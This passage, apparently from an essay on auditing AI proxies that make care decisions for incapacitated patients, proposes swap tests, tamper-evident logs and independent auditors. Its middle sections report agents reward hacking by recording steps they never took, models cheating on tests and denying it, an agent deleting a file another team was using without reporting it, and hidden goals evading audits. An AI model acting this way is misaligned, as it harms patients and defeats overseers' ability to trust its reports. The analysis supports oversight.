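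A second system, built by a different developer, could also check individual decisions. Suppose each system is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They would agree on the right answer in 64% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 4%, and disagree in 32%. Sending the disagreements to a person would leave few shared mistakes, but that person would have to decide almost a third of the cases. The mistakes would not really be independent, especially if both developers had started from the same language model. The two systems might then agree because they shared a fault.

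### Finding out whose message it is

Tests of facilitated communication are a precedent for checking whether an intermediary is delivering someone else's message. From the 1980s, many people with autism or other disabilities who could not speak appeared to communicate through this method, in which a helper supported the person's hand or arm while they typed. Parents read sentences they had never expected from their children. Some of the messages accused relatives of sexual abuse.

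Researchers tested who was writing by showing the disabled person and the helper each a picture that the other could not see. When the pictures differed, the typed word often named what the helper had seen, and it did not name what the disabled person had seen. Most helpers had no idea that they were producing the messages, so asking them would not have revealed who was writing.

The same design would work for the widower and his tablet. A nurse could show him a photograph of a dog while the software has a photograph of a boat on file, and then ask him, through the tablet, what he saw. If the answer is "boat", nobody should rely on the tablet's output to sell his house.

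An auditor could test for abuse by swapping the evidence the system receives. The auditor would recruit volunteers who can say what treatment they want, and have the system predict each volunteer's answers twice, once from the volunteer's own messages and once from those of a stranger of the same age with the same diagnosis. If both sets of predictions were equally accurate, they would not reflect anything specific the volunteer had written. ACPAgent, the Singapore prototype, might have done poorly on a test like this, because applying a single rule to everyone scored nearly as well. The auditor could then keep the messages the same and change the operator's instructions. If the recommendations changed with the instructions but not with the messages, the system would be presenting the operator's views as the patient's.

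The swap test matters for systems that are presented as reporting what an individual said. A population predictor would fail it, but that would not indicate dishonesty, because the predictor is not presented that way.

### Logs and access

These tests are of little use if the operator can change the system before a test and change it back afterwards. A tamper-evident log makes that harder. Each entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it, so altering one old entry makes every later code wrong. If the operator deposits the newest code with an outside body each day, it cannot rewrite the whole log without detection. For Ms P, the log should record the model version, the instructions, the threshold, the evidence, the output, and what her doctors did next.

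A log can prove that nobody has altered an entry since it was made, but not that the entry was true or complete. It should record what the system did without relying on the system's own account. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

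To rerun cases, an auditor only needs to be able to submit them to the exact version that patients are using, with the operator's real instructions and threshold. The auditor does not need source code, such as the code UnitedHealth has so far kept from the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case. Looking for a goal that the developer has hidden, or does not know about, takes deeper access. Published audits of models that researchers had deliberately given hidden goals have shown that outside teams can often find such a goal, especially with access to the model's training data or internal workings. They have also shown that a model may still have a hidden goal when an audit finds none.

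### A relative who chooses the evidence

A relative can also mislead a system that works as intended by withholding evidence. Suppose Mr D's son wants his father to have the feeding tube and uploads the church messages but not the one about Ron. The system recommends the tube based on the evidence it has. Changing the payer would make no difference, and the log would accurately record a misleading set of evidence. The widower's daughter could do the same for money by uploading only the letters in which her father said he did not care where he lived.

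The best protection is for the system to collect messages directly from the person's accounts, with permission he gave while he was well. Where relatives do supply evidence, the log should record who supplied what. The system could also point out gaps, such as a lack of messages from Mr D between 2015 and 2024, so that his wife could look for them. A screenshot should count for less than a message from the original account, since anyone can now use a chatbot to imitate his writing convincingly.

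An auditor could also rerun the AI without anything that one relative supplied and see whether the recommendation changed. Suppose the AI recommended a cheaper care home for a man, but not when it was rerun without the letters of his that his daughter had supplied. Someone with no stake in the inheritance should then read those letters before his house is sold. The change would not prove that the daughter had done anything wrong, because she may be the only person who kept his letters.

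She might also keep asking until she got the answer she wanted. If random variation alone led the system to recommend the cheaper home 20% of the time, she would have an 89% chance of getting that recommendation at least once in ten attempts. The log should therefore keep every attempt, and anyone relying on one answer should see the others.

### Misconduct that profits nobody

Some misconduct would benefit neither the operator nor a relative. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, sometimes take shortcuts that make an unfinished task look finished. Researchers call this "reward hacking". An AI proxy with 300 patients to review by evening might record that it had checked the nurses' notes when it had not opened them.

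In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of this behaviour. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

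Cheating rates differ widely between models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal gives 62.8% for an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) lists 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

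A proxy's work differs from these tasks, so the percentages may not carry over. But *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes the natural inference in its headline, and some evidence supports it. InternetUA also mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. An operator choosing a model for patients like Ms P would need a good reason to pick one from the bottom of that list.

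Even at the best rate of 0.8%, a system that made decisions for 10,000 patients would fake a step for 80 of them. An auditor who examined 100 decisions at random would have a 45% chance of finding no cheating, and would need to examine about 373 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. Auditors would have to compare the log with something outside the system, such as the hospital's own record of who opened the nurses' notes. They could also plant a clear statement in a test patient's messages, perhaps that she had once refused dialysis, and see whether the system found it.

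### Who would check, and what should stop the system

An operator should test its own system, but others should test it too, because the operator chose the settings that may be at fault. An auditor whom the operator hires and can replace is not much better. A regulator should choose the auditors and charge all operators a levy to pay for them. The Office of the Public Guardian already covers its costs from fees, so there is precedent for this. The Office would need technical staff and a much faster process, because 198 working days, or more than nine months, is too long for a decision about dialysis.

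Detecting abuse also requires someone to see the patients in person. In Minnesota, before appointing a guardian, a court may send a visitor with no stake in the case to meet the person and ask what she thinks of the candidate. Similar visitors could make unannounced visits to a random sample of patients with AI proxies. They might find a man who pulls at his feeding tube every evening while his records describe him as comfortable. For patients with no family, these visits may be the only check that doesn't start from computer records.

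Courts already have lists of warning signs for human guardians. The National Center for State Courts' *Adopting a guardianship review protocol* lists late or incomplete accounts, unexplained changes in the value of assets, a lack of visitors, and guardians who do not cooperate. An AI proxy needs its own list, which the regulator should publish before the proxy makes its first decision, so that nobody has to argue about the standard after something has gone wrong.

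| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Undisclosed change to the model, instructions or threshold | Suspend at once |
| Altered or missing log entries, or refusal to give auditors access | Suspend at once |
| System ignored a patient's objection or recorded a step it never took | Suspend at once until the operator finds the cause |
| Changing the payer shifts recommendations in one direction | Repeat on new cases within a week; suspend if the result recurs |
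| Estimates differ from sealed answers by more than an agreed margin | Repeat with other patients; suspend if the result recurs |
| Late reports, or a rise in complaints | Investigate |

The statistical triggers need a repeat test because a monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 46% chance of wrongly flagging a sound system at least once a year. Requiring two positive results in a row cuts that to about 3%, but it can delay detection of a real bias. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting the bias, the test and its repeat will both detect it only 64% of the time in any one month, though the chance of catching it within three months is about 95%.

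Suspending the system can also harm patients. If it stopped making decisions and doctors carried on with treatment, Ms P could spend months on a machine she would have refused. Whoever took over could still use a search of her messages, provided the fault was in the threshold and not in the search.

After a suspension, if the operator had kept the old version and the records, an auditor could correct the fault, rerun every past decision, and list the patients whose recommendations changed. This is impossible with a human proxy. Treatment could change the same day for the patients still alive, and the families of the others would at least learn what had happened. When a Minnesota judge removes a guardian for failing one person, the court does not systematically check how he has treated the others in his care.
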